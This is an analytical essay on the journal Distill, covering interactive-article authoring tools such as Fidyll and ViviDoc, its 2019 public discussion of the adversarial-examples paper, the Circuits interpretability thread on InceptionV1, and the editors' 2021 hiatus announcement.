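Even if the benefit is modest, interactive articles may be worth making if they take less work. Conlen's dissertation describes several attempts to reduce that work. Idyll is a markup language, a way of adding instructions to plain text. An author can connect a slider to a variable, and every sentence or graphic that uses the variable updates when the reader moves the slider. Its standard library provides common controls, so authors don't have to program them. Idyll was still too technical for some people, so Conlen also helped build Idyll Studio, a visual editor, and Fidyll, a simpler language that can turn one source file into an interactive article, a low-motion page, a slideshow, a video or a PDF.

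For *Fidyll*, Conlen and Heer (2022) held half-hour interviews with seven people who made such material. Several wanted to publish in more formats but lacked the time, and one said of the design work, "It's work that is not even seen." Conlen and Heer then wrote three articles in Fidyll and counted the lines of markup that were not narrative text. Their article on a statistical method needed 320 such lines, compared with 3,337 in Idyll for the three underlying page formats. Across the three articles, Fidyll reduced these lines by 82 to 90% for all the formats together and by 33 to 82% for a single format.

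The savings in hours are probably much smaller. Fidyll generated the Idyll code used in the comparison, and a person might have written it more concisely. The count also excludes the code that draws the graphics, which the author has to supply. Much of Goh and Carter's work went into that code, so Fidyll would have helped them mainly with arranging and connecting the graphics.

Fidyll also makes it easy to build diagrams that show precomputed results instead of calculating them in the browser. For an article on climate policy, it ran the underlying model for all 22 settings a reader could reach, which took just under an hour on a laptop. This is practical for a slow model, but the reader can see only the results the author prepared.

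Language models can now write the drawing code as well. In *ViviDoc*, Tang, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a topic into an interactive page. One AI agent plans the sections, another offers a choice of styles, a third writes the text and code, and a fourth checks for faults. The author can edit the plan before any code is written and request changes by chat afterwards.

For each diagram, the plan lists the variables, what appears on the screen, how the reader's actions change it, and what the reader should notice. In one example, the reader drags a slider to change a circle's radius and should notice that the circumference divided by the diameter stays at about 3.14. The planning agent therefore needs the lesson before the diagram exists. That works for explaining settled ideas, but Goh learned something from his diagram that he had not planned to show.

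To test the system, Tang and colleagues collected 101 topics from existing interactive documents, including some from Distill. Twelve people rated pages on nine of the topics without knowing which system had produced them. ViviDoc averaged 4.43 out of 5 for the richness of its content and 4.33 for the design of its interactions. The best of three general-purpose agent systems scored 2.79 and 3.55. In an automatic test, 92% of the controls responded when the underlying model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but only 65% responded when it was Mistral Small, a smaller model.

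These results show that ViviDoc is better than other automatic systems at this task. Tang and colleagues did not compare its pages with the human-made documents that supplied the topics, or test what readers learned. The automatic test counts a control as working if anything on the page changes, so a slider that displayed a wrong formula would pass. Goh's reviewer and readers caught mistakes of this kind.

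In a separate study, 12 people with backgrounds in visualization, educational technology or computer science each made two documents with ViviDoc. All of them gave it the top score for ease of use, and their overall satisfaction with the documents averaged 4.58 out of 5. Tang and colleagues estimate that making an interactive article by hand often takes days or weeks, but they did not time anyone doing it, with or without ViviDoc. They measure efficiency by the number of characters the system produces per second, which does not account for the quality of the page.

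## The adversarial examples debate: reviews published as articles

Most of Distill's experiments concerned how authors present research, but in 2019 the editors also tried to change how researchers review it. They asked researchers to test and criticise a famous paper published elsewhere, then published the criticisms as signed articles with the authors' replies attached. Distill eventually made its ordinary reviews public too, but those did not count as publications.

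### What the paper claimed

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a neural network make a mistake. Changes invisible to a person can make an otherwise accurate classifier label a photo of a cat as a deer. Many researchers treated this as a defect caused by accidents in the training data or by the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions. If so, better training might remove it.

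Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues disagreed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that a classifier uses any pattern that helps it predict the label, including patterns in photographs that predict the label well but that people cannot see and a small change can reverse. An attacker who reverses them fools the classifier. The same attack often fools a second, separately trained network, and the six MIT researchers argued that this happens because both networks have learned the same patterns.

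They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

E[ min over δ of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

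For example, suppose a feature averages 0.3 in the direction of the label. If an attacker can shift it by 0.1, the average falls to 0.2 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2, so the feature is useful but non-robust.

### The relabelling experiment

To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely wrong to a person:

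1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes.
2. Choose a target class for each training photo, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every cat into a deer.
3. Alter the photo slightly until the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Replace the photo's label with the target class.
5. Train a new classifier on these photos alone, and test it on ordinary photos with correct labels.

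They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of a larger photo collection.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because a network that learned from the visible animals would label every cat a deer and score close to zero. The network must have learned something from the invisible changes that also applies to untouched photos.

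In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues instead tried to remove the non-robust features from the photos. Ordinary training on the modified photos produced a classifier that resisted attacks much better than usual.

### How Distill organised the discussion

The paper appeared on 6 May 2019 and attracted attention quickly. By 27 June, Nathan VanHoudnos was presenting it to a journal club at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (VanHoudnos, *Journal Club Discussion*, 2019). Distill published its response on 6 August. Ferenc Huszár, who discusses papers on his blog, had suggested the format. Olah edited the comments, and his colleague Ludwig Schubert assembled them.

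Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) write in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some commenters were already working on the original paper's results, and that the editors approached others as experts. The commenters wrote six comments, and the paper's authors replied.

Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, who had written Distill's article on momentum, had both doubted the relabelling result, but each rebuilt the experiment from scratch and reproduced it. Nakkiran also trained networks on the "robust" photos that the authors had released, and the networks showed some resistance to attack. This is a weaker check because he did not construct the photos himself. No commenter reported a failed replication.

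### Attacks that contain no features

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) narrowed the claim more than any other comment. An ordinary attack changes a photo in whatever direction makes the network more confident of the target class. Nakkiran suspected that this also adds real features of that class. For instance, planes usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that makes the network classify a dog as a plane may also make the picture slightly bluer.

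To avoid this, he trained ten more networks on the same photos and searched for changes that fooled the original network while the other ten still gave the right answer. His attack minimised the original network's loss on the target class plus the other networks' average loss on the true class. He then tested whether these changes fooled a newly trained network, and used them to repeat the relabelling experiment, giving every photo the label of the next class in the list.

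| Attack | Fools a new network in the same way | Retrained network's accuracy on correct labels | Retrained network's accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a limit per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, with a limit per pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, with a limit on the total change | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, with a limit on the total change | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

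With Nakkiran's attack, the retrained network learned what a person would from the wrong labels, and called cats deer. The invisible changes barely helped it classify real photos. The standard attack still worked, though less well than in the original paper, probably because Nakkiran used different attack settings.

He also built a problem with no non-robust features. The images were entirely black or white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve this problem and withstand very large changes to the images. But when Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 images until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel (where black and white are about 2 apart) flipped almost every answer. If he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Here the vulnerability came from overfitting, which means fitting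 the accidents of a particular training set.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs will not remove the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's attacks did not transfer between networks and that networks trained on them learned nothing useful, as their explanation of transfer predicted.

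The reply is fair, but the paper's title says outright that adversarial examples are not bugs, and Nakkiran wrote that many people had understood it that way. The authors thanked him for pointing out the misunderstanding and promised to clarify the paper. A footnote in the final version cites Nakkiran and says that adversarial examples may also arise in other ways.

### Where the accuracy came from

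Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the relabelling result could be explained by the attacks adding faint traces of ordinary, robust features, which the new network then learned from. He took ten features that he could prove were robust and trained a simple classifier on the relabelled photos using only those ten. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on real photos, so some robust information had leaked in. With the fixed rule, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.

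The authors explained the difference with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can move by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is initially unrelated to them, but the attack moves it toward each photo's new label and creates a weak correlation. Under the fixed rule, the feature still strongly indicates the original animal, and a shift of 0.1 cannot reverse it. They had designed the fixed-rule version partly for this reason.

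Goh's comment therefore weakened the result in one row of the table and strengthened the result in the row below it. He also appears to have compared his 23.5% with the wrong total. He used 88%, which matches the paper's result for Restricted ImageNet, but he tested on CIFAR-10, where the total was 63.3%, so leakage could account for over a third of the accuracy rather than about a quarter.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace (2019) questioned whether the attacks were necessary. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, until it classified about 63% of the photos correctly, then kept only the 18,768 training photos it had misclassified, unaltered and labeled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these photos reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set.

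Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one. The authors replied that if the new network copies useful features, his explanation is the same as their hypothesis. They also argued that copying alone cannot explain when the method works, because Nakkiran's labels also came from a trained network, yet a new network learned nothing useful from them. Their reply seems right. Wallace showed that the effect is broader than adversarial examples, but not that the authors had misread their experiment.

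### Definitions and wider uses

In his other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh found a weakness in the definition of these features. For a linear feature, robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus the size of the attack times the feature's sensitivity. Mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, very sensitive one can therefore produce a feature that meets the definition, although all its useful information is robust. Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous, because under it every dataset has useful, non-robust features.

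The authors agreed with Goh that they needed a better definition, but argued that their experiment ruled out the case he described. An attack on his mixed feature would change only the useless part, and the new network would then learn the wrong label from the useful part. Goh had also noticed that the experiment could distinguish the two cases. His criticism weakened the theory more than the evidence, and the authors added a remark about it to the paper.

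The remaining comments mostly extended the paper. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that non-robust features are one case of a familiar problem, networks' reliance on superficial correlations, and that researchers should study more kinds of robustness than resistance to tiny changes. The authors agreed. *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (Nakano, 2019) tested whether robust networks are better at style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. Replacing an ordinary network with a robust one of the same design greatly improved the results.

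Nakano could not explain why VGG, an older kind of network, does this well without special training. The authors ran new experiments and found that VGG's early layers were almost as robust as those of the robust network. A later paper, *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, offers another explanation, that newer networks have difficulty because of connections VGG lacks. The main dispute continued in 2025 with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons.

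### What reviewers received for their work

*Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process* (2019) describes conference reviewers as donating their time anonymously, without pay or attribution, while submissions to NeurIPS rose by 50% in a year. Distill's commenters signed their work, and each comment had its own DOI, a permanent identifier that lets others cite it. They could present an experiment as their own result, instead of putting it in a report that only the authors and a few officials would read closely.

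Other researchers cited the comments. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) cites Nakkiran's comment as a Distill publication. Ilyas and colleagues cite three of the comments in their final version and thank Nakkiran for suggesting another experiment.

Publishing the comments together also let the authors answer one critic with another's data, as they did with Wallace. In a confidential review, only the people handling the paper could have followed that exchange. But a junior researcher may hesitate to criticise a prominent group in a signed comment, and the tone of the discussion was warm throughout. The format also gave the authors the last word on every comment, and the editors did not rule on who was right.

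The paper also went through confidential review at NeurIPS, which accepted it. The three anonymous reports that NeurIPS (2019) published contain sensible questions but no replications. One reviewer worried that the definition of a feature might look too simple, a concern close to Goh's, and complained that the authors had hidden essential details in the appendices. None of the reviewers proposed anything like Nakkiran's attack. The area chair wrote in a one-paragraph verdict that the reviewers had all agreed about the paper's merits early in the process. Unlike Distill's commenters, a conference also has to decide which papers to accept.

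### Did they really work harder?

Distill's editors wrote in their 2021 hiatus notice that reviewers will spend "orders of magnitude more energy" when they think a paper matters and expect others to treat their review as a scientific contribution. The 2019 discussion supports the general idea, since some commenters spent weeks on replications and new experiments, but nobody published a count of their hours.

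For comparison, LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who had reviewed for journals in various fields and found in *Scientific sinkhole* that a first review took a median of four hours. *The political economy of academic publishing* reported an average of 7.35 hours in a survey of Austrian social scientists. Two full working weeks, or 80 hours, would be 20 times the first figure and about 11 times the second, roughly one order of magnitude more. Two orders of magnitude above LeBlanc's median would be 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, and the editors reported nothing that long.

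The comparison also makes the format look better than it is, because this was an unusual paper. The editors chose it for the interest it had aroused, and it stayed famous. Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2019 Paper* (2026) ranks it 11th among that year's papers at the conference. Some commenters were working on it before Distill approached them, so they would have done part of the work anyway. Editors also helped to start some of this work. Nakkiran thanks Olah for motivating his comment, and Goh credits Carter with starting the project on leakage.

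The discussion also depended on the authors' cooperation. They had released their code, models and data, which made replication much easier, and they explained their setup and ran further experiments. Authors with a weak paper have less reason to agree to public examination. With only one discussion, we cannot separate the effects of signed credit, an exciting topic and helpful authors.

The Unjournal, which regularly commissions evaluations of research, mostly in economics and other social sciences, is a better guide to what reviewers will do for less famous work. Its evaluators reported spending a median of eight hours each, with a range of 3 to 32 (Reinstein, 2025, *Inside The Unjournal*). The median is twice what LeBlanc and colleagues found, and even the longest evaluation took less than one working week.

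A large conference also could not spend weeks on each review. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) estimate in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 needed 184,000 hours of reviewing, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. At 80 hours per review, they would need about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 years of full-time work. Distill's editors thought reviewers should concentrate on controversial and important papers instead of reviewing every paper at such length, and that authors could publish most of the rest themselves.

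## The Circuits thread: a series of short articles as one publication

The adversarial examples debate collected critics' responses to one finished paper. In March 2020, Distill instead began publishing small results on whether people could understand a neural network by going through it neuron by neuron, a question nobody was close to answering. The network was InceptionV1, which has about 10,000 neurons. Distill called the new format a thread and described it as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of collected essays.

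### How a thread worked

A thread consisted of short articles on one narrow topic, with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields placed between them. Distill invited the articles and added each one when it was ready. Contributors organised the work in #circuits, a Slack channel open to anyone, where people proposed articles and newcomers could ask for a small project. Earlier authors decided whether to include a new article, and an uninvolved editor would settle any disagreement. The published rules did not include scoring by outside reviewers, and Distill told readers to treat everything in the thread as early-stage, exploratory research.

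The founders chose this format because a circuit is an unusual subject for a machine learning paper. A typical paper shows that a new method beats others on some test, whereas a paper on one circuit would often describe fewer than a dozen features. Olah and colleagues also pointed out that researchers had no shared way of judging interpretability work. Some wanted benchmarks, and others wanted studies of whether explanations help users. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of the natural sciences, in which researchers make claims about a particular object and others try to disprove them. A correct claim about ten neurons does not beat a benchmark or obviously help a user, so reviewers applying either of the other standards would have had little to score.

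The format also addressed the editors' worry about authors holding back early results. The editors planned to try two threads and then decide whether the idea was any good.

### The three claims of "Zoom In"

"Zoom In" opened the thread with three claims that its authors called speculative. They modeled these on the three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought that stating a strong version of a belief was useful even if part of it might be wrong.

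Their first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted sum of the neurons in one layer, and in the simplest case it is a single neuron. As evidence they described three kinds of neuron in InceptionV1. Curve detectors respond to curved edges at a particular angle. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side of their patch of the image and smooth texture on the other, which often occurs where a sharp object meets a blurred background. The third kind responds to dogs' heads seen from any angle.

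Polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars, count against a simple version of this claim. But a feature can be any direction, so a neuron with no single meaning may be a mixture of features that nobody has separated yet. That makes the claim more plausible and also harder to refute.

The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously. Curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. The weights between two of these neurons form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each position in the image patch. If both neurons respond most strongly to the same angle, the positive weights trace a curve. The later neuron therefore fires when several short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights at the same positions,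 so they suppress the later neuron.

The dog circuit in InceptionV1 spans four layers. Separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to either. Olah (2020) reported a test of this account in the slides for a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. When the team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is good evidence because the circuit predicted that specific failure, but the result takes up one line on a slide. "Zoom In" had promised an article that would analyse the dog circuit in depth and edit its weights, but the thread never included one.

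The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks and tasks. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several other image networks, but called this evidence anecdotal. They explained that two neurons can be strongly correlated without detecting the same thing. For example, a neuron that detects fur might correlate strongly with one that detects dogs' bodies.

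The thread later provided better evidence of universality for one family of neurons. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found similar neurons in three other networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also compared how three other networks build these neurons. In each case, the weights consisted mainly of one component for fine texture and one for smooth texture, on opposite sides, as in InceptionV1. All of these networks classify photographs, so the result provides little evidence of universality across tasks.

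### The case for curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) deliberately chose curves as the subject of *Curve Detectors*. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for things like ears or faces. Curves lie between the two and are easy to draw. The researchers studied ten neurons in an early layer, 3b, and concentrated on neuron 379. They separated four claims: that curves cause the neurons to fire, that many sorts of curve do so, that the neurons have no other important function, and that together they cover every angle.

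The researchers began with feature visualization, which uses optimisation to generate an image that makes a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The images always showed curves, even when the researchers rewarded the procedure for producing varied ones. Since the procedure adds only what makes the neuron fire more, this is evidence that curves cause the neuron to fire. However, the method shows only what makes a neuron fire most strongly, and the neuron could respond weakly to something quite different.

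Next they looked at how the neuron responded to ordinary photographs from ImageNet, the network's training set. Neuron 379 fired for just 11% of them. Photographs that excited it strongly contained clear curves at the right angle, and those that excited it weakly had flatter, tilted or broken curves. The photographs that inhibited it most had curves at a very different angle. But many of the photographs that excited it most showed clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector.

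To rule this out, the researchers traced the neuron's response back one layer. They multiplied each earlier neuron's output by the weight connecting it to neuron 379 to get its exact contribution to the sum, then drew the largest contributions as images. The images showed the curved rims of the clocks.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. His labels matched the strength of the response well, but many photographs he had called unrelated still made the neuron fire. After hours of looking at curves, he had started to see afterimages and could not tell faint curves from illusions. The one-layer tracing showed subtle curves in many of these photographs, and the article concludes that the neuron was sometimes better than a person at spotting them.

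That may be right, but the researchers used one of their own tools to overrule the human labels that were meant to check the neuron. A second person labelling the same photographs would have shown how often people make such mistakes.

Strong responses are also rare. After the researchers adjusted for this, the neuron fired weakly or not at all on most of the photographs labelled as curves. They blamed this partly on labelling errors, which were also why they did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual chart of how many targets a detector finds and how many false alarms it raises. Instead they weighted each response by its strength. For example, a response of 100 that occurs once in a thousand cases adds 0.1 to the average output, while a response of 5 that occurs once in a hundred adds 0.05. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of what the neuron passes on,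 which leaves a lot to explain by mislabelling and noise.

The remaining tests did not use human labels. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one curve detector, its response faded and the detector for the next angle responded instead. The ten neurons leave some gaps between angles, and other neurons that each respond to two angles help fill them.

The researchers also drew thousands of artificial curves, varying the angle and the tightness of the bend. Some excited the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average response to photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners produced a weaker response, which grew as the corners became rounder. Tiny changes in angle or bend could alter the response greatly, so the detectors are fragile.

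The last line of evidence came in a separate article, *Curve Circuits*, in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out an algorithm from the network's weights and used it to build curve detectors by hand. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did. This was a demanding test of the researchers' understanding, and it shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves. It can't show that the trained neurons do nothing else, because the match was approximate and the drawings contained only shapes that the researchers had thought of.

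The evidence that curves make these neurons fire is very strong, but the evidence that nothing else does is weaker. Deciding which responses belong to the feature a neuron detects can also be a matter of judgement. One neuron in the next layer looked like a curve detector with odd secondary responses until the researchers noticed that it detected the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. At a rate of ten neurons a month, studying the whole network would take 83 years. They responded to this concern by saying that a family's basic function is usually clear within seconds, and that they had understood curve detectors at first glance. If so, they spent most of those months trying to persuade sceptics.

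### What the thread published

The thread's contents page lists nine articles, of which four date from 2020 and five appeared within ten weeks in early 2021:

- 10 March 2020: "Zoom In".
- 2020: *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, a catalogue of the neurons in the first five layers. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter, summarised the progression from raw pixels to simple shapes, eyes and crude detectors for very small heads.
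- 2020: "Curve Detectors".
- 2020: Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described how networks learn many transformed copies of one feature, such as the same curve at different angles, and connect them with symmetric weights.
- 27 January 2021: "High-Low Frequency Detectors".
- 30 January 2021: "Curve Circuits".
- 4 February 2021: Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Visualizing Weights* (2021), explained the methods behind the thread's diagrams.
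- 5 April 2021: Voss and colleagues, in *Branch Specialization* (2021), showed that when designers split a layer into parallel branches, related features gather in one of them. One branch of layer 3b contains 96 of its 480 neurons but all 30 of its curve-related features. By chance, the probability of that is less than one in 10²⁰, although this branch also differs from the others in the size of the patch its neurons look at.
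- 8 April 2021: Petrov, Voss and colleagues, in *Weight Banding* (2021), described stripes in the weights of the last layer of many image networks.

### Who wrote and who criticised

Distill had promised critical commentary from experts, but the thread's contents page lists no separate comments. "Branch Specialization" ends with a signed response by Matthew Nolan, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, and Ian Hawes, a doctoral student there. "Zoom In", "Curve Detectors", "High-Low Frequency Detectors", "Visualizing Weights" and "Weight Banding" have no such response. By comparison, the adversarial examples paper received six comments.

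Nolan and Hawes were enthusiastic. They wrote that many neuroscientists would expect each specialised brain area to need its own developmental mechanism, whereas specialisation in these networks emerged without such instructions. They noted major differences between brains and artificial networks, and suggested experiments. They did not dispute any result, and Nolan had already commented on a draft of the article. Their response is interesting but offers little of the criticism that the format was supposed to provide.

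More criticism happened in private or on Slack. Vincent Tjeng, for instance, is thanked for his comments in six of the articles. Ordinary Distill articles had public reviews, but here readers could see only the names of the people thanked.

The thread's citation names nine authors, seven of whom gave OpenAI as their affiliation on at least one article. The other two, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, wrote a code notebook for "Visualizing Weights". Olah, one of Distill's editors, co-wrote every article. In his 2020 talk he said that the Slack channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and that about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits. By January 2021 the channel had more than 600 members, but all nine articles came from the same team.

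The admission rule cannot have helped outsiders contribute. "Zoom In" had six authors, all of whom worked at OpenAI, so from the second article onwards, anyone outside the company needed approval from its employees. The rule did not specify whether a rejected outsider could appeal to the uninvolved editor. There is no record of anyone being refused, and perhaps few outsiders had the time to finish an article. Even so, the acting-editor rule was meant to keep close colleagues from judging one another's work, and in the thread they normally did so.

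### The thread on self-organizing systems

Distill's second thread, on differentiable self-organizing systems, also had a group of regular authors. Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo and Eyvind Niklasson of Google and the biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University wrote all four of its articles. Greydanus, who wrote the article on value learning, joined them for one.

The articles in Distill's thread on self-organizing systems studied grids of cells in which a small neural network repeatedly updates each cell based on its neighbours. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), which Distill published before it set up the thread, a single cell grows into a picture of a lizard. Readers can erase part of the lizard and watch it grow back. Later articles trained cells to agree on which handwritten digit they formed, and to produce textures. The last article attacked the group's earlier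 models and found that a few hostile cells could mislead the others.

The Circuits thread was easier to join halfway through because each article includes a working model that readers can try to make fail. A reader of "Curve Circuits" needs to know what a curve detector is, which layers come before it and why people doubted that it existed.

### What the format gained and lost

The clearest benefit of the format was room for small results. Schubert found the stripes described in "Weight Banding" by accident and took them for a bug. Petrov and colleagues then trained a network on photographs rotated 90 degrees, and the stripes rotated too. Removing a step that averages over the whole image eliminated the stripes in two of three standard networks. The authors acknowledged that they had no practical recommendation, which a conference paper would probably have needed.

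It is less clear that threads sped up publication. Olah ran early versions of the curve experiments in mid-2018, about two years before "Curve Detectors" appeared. "Zoom In" summarised the hand-built curve detectors in March 2020, but the article describing them appeared almost eleven months later. The format did let the team publish its main claims early, but readers had to wait for much of the evidence.

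The continuity of the series helped its authors more than its readers. Each article could reuse the neurons, diagrams and terms of the earlier ones, and "Zoom In" included a glossary. But "Visualizing Weights", which explains how to read the diagrams, came seventh, and it acknowledged that earlier articles had used the methods without discussing them properly. Anyone arriving in 2021 had to read the series roughly in the order the team wrote it, a small example of the research debt that Distill was founded to reduce.

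The series has no final article assessing which of the three claims had held up. Cammarata and colleagues had planned three articles on curves, but only two appeared. The third would have tested universality directly by comparing curve detectors across networks. Petrov and colleagues ended the ninth article by calling the small scale of circuits a major limitation and hoping that larger structures would help. The Transformer Circuits Thread, which is presented as building on this work, dates the original series from March 2020 to April 2021, but Distill's page still tells readers to expect more articles.

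## The 2021 hiatus: why Distill stopped

On 2 July 2021, twelve weeks after the last article in the Circuits thread, Distill's editors announced that the journal would take a year off, which they might extend indefinitely. They would finish reviewing the articles they already had, and the journal's two threads could continue. Other authors could keep using Distill's template and either publish their articles themselves or submit them to a venue such as VISxAI, a workshop on visualization for AI.

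Olah, Cammarata, Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted "Distill Hiatus", the essay announcing the break. The editors admitted they were burnt out, but they spent most of the essay arguing that a journal had been the wrong structure for their goals.

### The theory behind the journal

The founders had thought of Distill as an adapter that would connect unusual work to the ordinary system of academic rewards. The theory went roughly like this:

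1. Many researchers would write explanations and interactive articles if this helped their careers.
2. It doesn't help, because institutions don't take such work seriously unless a journal has published it.
3. A journal for such work will therefore bring its authors credit, and more people will write it.

By 2021 the editors had rejected the second step. They now thought that open-minded institutions credited good work wherever it appeared and that conservative ones didn't credit it even when a journal published it, so a journal could only make a difference to the institutions in between. In a podcast interview released that August, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah called these "a pretty small group". He spoke of Distill as if it were still running, so he probably recorded the interview before the hiatus announcement.

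The editors published no figures, survey or list of cases for any of this, though they may have heard from authors whose employers did or didn't count a Distill article. Their sample was also skewed. On the corrected version of Anderson's count, about 70% of Distill's authors in mid-2018 worked at Google, and the Circuits team worked at OpenAI. The editors would therefore have met many open-minded employers and few that a journal might sway.

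Distill may also have lacked the credentials that conservative institutions look for. In Italy, for example, grant and promotion decisions depend partly on whether a journal is in Web of Science or Scopus, two commercial databases. Distill's guide for authors advertised Google Scholar, CrossRef and the Library of Congress, but neither of those databases. Some institutions may therefore have ignored Distill for bureaucratic reasons, not because its articles were strange.

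### Effort, skill and credit

The editors also concluded that the main obstacle to producing these articles was the work each one took and the rare mix of scientific and design skills it needed. Olah told 80,000 Hours that people made such articles because they felt they had to. Even if an employer treated a tutorial like a normal paper, he said, it would take "five times more effort" to produce.

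If his estimate is right, an author who cares only about credit gets a fifth as much of it per hour by writing for Distill. The employer would have to count the article as five papers to make up the difference. The estimate therefore shows that the reward a journal can offer is too small, but not that rewards are irrelevant. Distill did offer a larger reward, its $10,000 prize, but the organisers never announced a winner, so nobody found out whether more money or prestige would have attracted more authors.

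The editors had seen for years how much work these articles take, which is strong evidence that they are hard to produce. The evidence that a shortage of authors kept the journal small is weaker. Distill had published only 12 papers by August 2018, but its editors were also badly overstretched, and a shortage of editors would have produced the same low number. To tell which shortage was responsible, we would need to know how many submissions the editors received and how many they turned away or left waiting, but they didn't publish those numbers.

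The argument may also be out of date. Language models can now write much of the code for a diagram, which was a large part of the work in 2021. If articles become much easier to make, credit could become the main obstacle again.

### What the journal had been good for

The editors still thought Distill had done a lot of good. The Distill essay attributes this to mentoring authors, a template that many people used elsewhere, excellent articles by the people involved, and the encouragement and community that authors received. None of these requires the power to accept or reject articles, so the editors concluded that the journal itself had contributed little.

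Greydanus's experience supports the first item. In his blog post on *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, he wrote that the editors had taught him the skills and ways of thinking that his article needed.

But this conclusion is somewhat at odds with what Olah told 80,000 Hours, that Distill had given its editors "a little bit of credibility" to organise experiments such as the adversarial examples discussion. Someone with a blog could also have asked experts to write comments, but busy people might have been less willing to spend weeks on them without getting a publication. Being a journal probably mattered more for these experiments than the essay suggests.

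### Mentor and judge

The 2018 rules had already tried to separate mentoring from editing. The Distill essay explains why combining the two kept causing trouble. Mentors help most when they join a project at the start, share the author's interests and have chosen how many people to take on. Editors usually see an article after its foundations are set, and have to deal with everyone who submits. Many authors also didn't realise how much work lay ahead.

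Sometimes an editor did so much work on an article that its authors offered them co-authorship. The editors thought this would have been a healthy way to reward tens of hours of work, but a co-author can't independently decide whether to accept the article. Another editor could make the decision, but Distill would then have one more article with an editor's name on it, and critics were already complaining about those.

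### Editor and author

The editors defended writing for their own journal. They said few people were excited about interactive articles, so it was natural for the same people to edit and write them. Some had become editors only after publishing in Distill. The articles took immense effort, and the editors suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who kept quiet. They argued that the structure was probably at fault if it made something useful to the public look corrupt.

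The point about numbers is a good explanation of why so many editors were authors. Readers' satisfaction is a weaker defence, because it can show that the articles were worth reading but not whether an outsider's article would have received the same treatment, which was closer to what critics like Anderson were worried about. Moving the articles to the editors' own websites would end the complaint, because nobody expects a personal website to be impartial. It would also end the checks by acting editors, which had at least put someone from outside in charge of the decision.

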